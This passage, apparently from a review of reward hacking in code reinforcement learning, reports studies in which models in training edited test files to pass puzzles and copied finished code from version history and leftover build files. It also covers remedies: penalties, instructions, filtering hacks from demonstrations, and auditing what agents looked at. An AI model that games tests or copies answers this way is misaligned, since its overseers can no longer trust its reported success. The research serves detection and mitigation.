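Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model with the most severe hacking. Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all brought hacking below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and the model kept improving at the real puzzle. Instructions not to modify the tests suppressed hacking faster but reduced the share of puzzles the model really solved, to zero with the stricter wording. Removing the hacks from o4-mini's solutions before fine-tuning worked best, keeping hacking near zero while the model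 solved about 78% of the puzzles. Demonstrations can pass on exploits if the only check on them is the same faulty test, which qualifies OpenAI's 2016 suggestion to let agents learn from demonstrations.

Hacks are easy to detect in Countdown-Code because every one involves an edit to a file. Large software projects offer more loopholes. *Maco-RL* (2026) found that models in training were copying finished code from the project's version history and from leftover build files. It removed these sources and restored the original test files before scoring.

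Tests can also accept wrong programs when nobody has tampered with them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) ran 873 solutions from a set used to train a programming model. Of these, 19.4% passed their tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in a case that the task described. Some were presumably honest mistakes, but a reward based on the tests would still reinforce them. Adding tests can introduce other errors. When language models wrote tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct fix.

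*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that closing known leaks is not enough, because some shortcuts depend on how the agent gathers information while it works. It recommends also checking what the agent looked at during each attempt and correcting the reward when a success relied on a shortcut. The finished code alone doesn't provide enough information to make that correction, because a copied fix may be identical to one the agent worked out itself.
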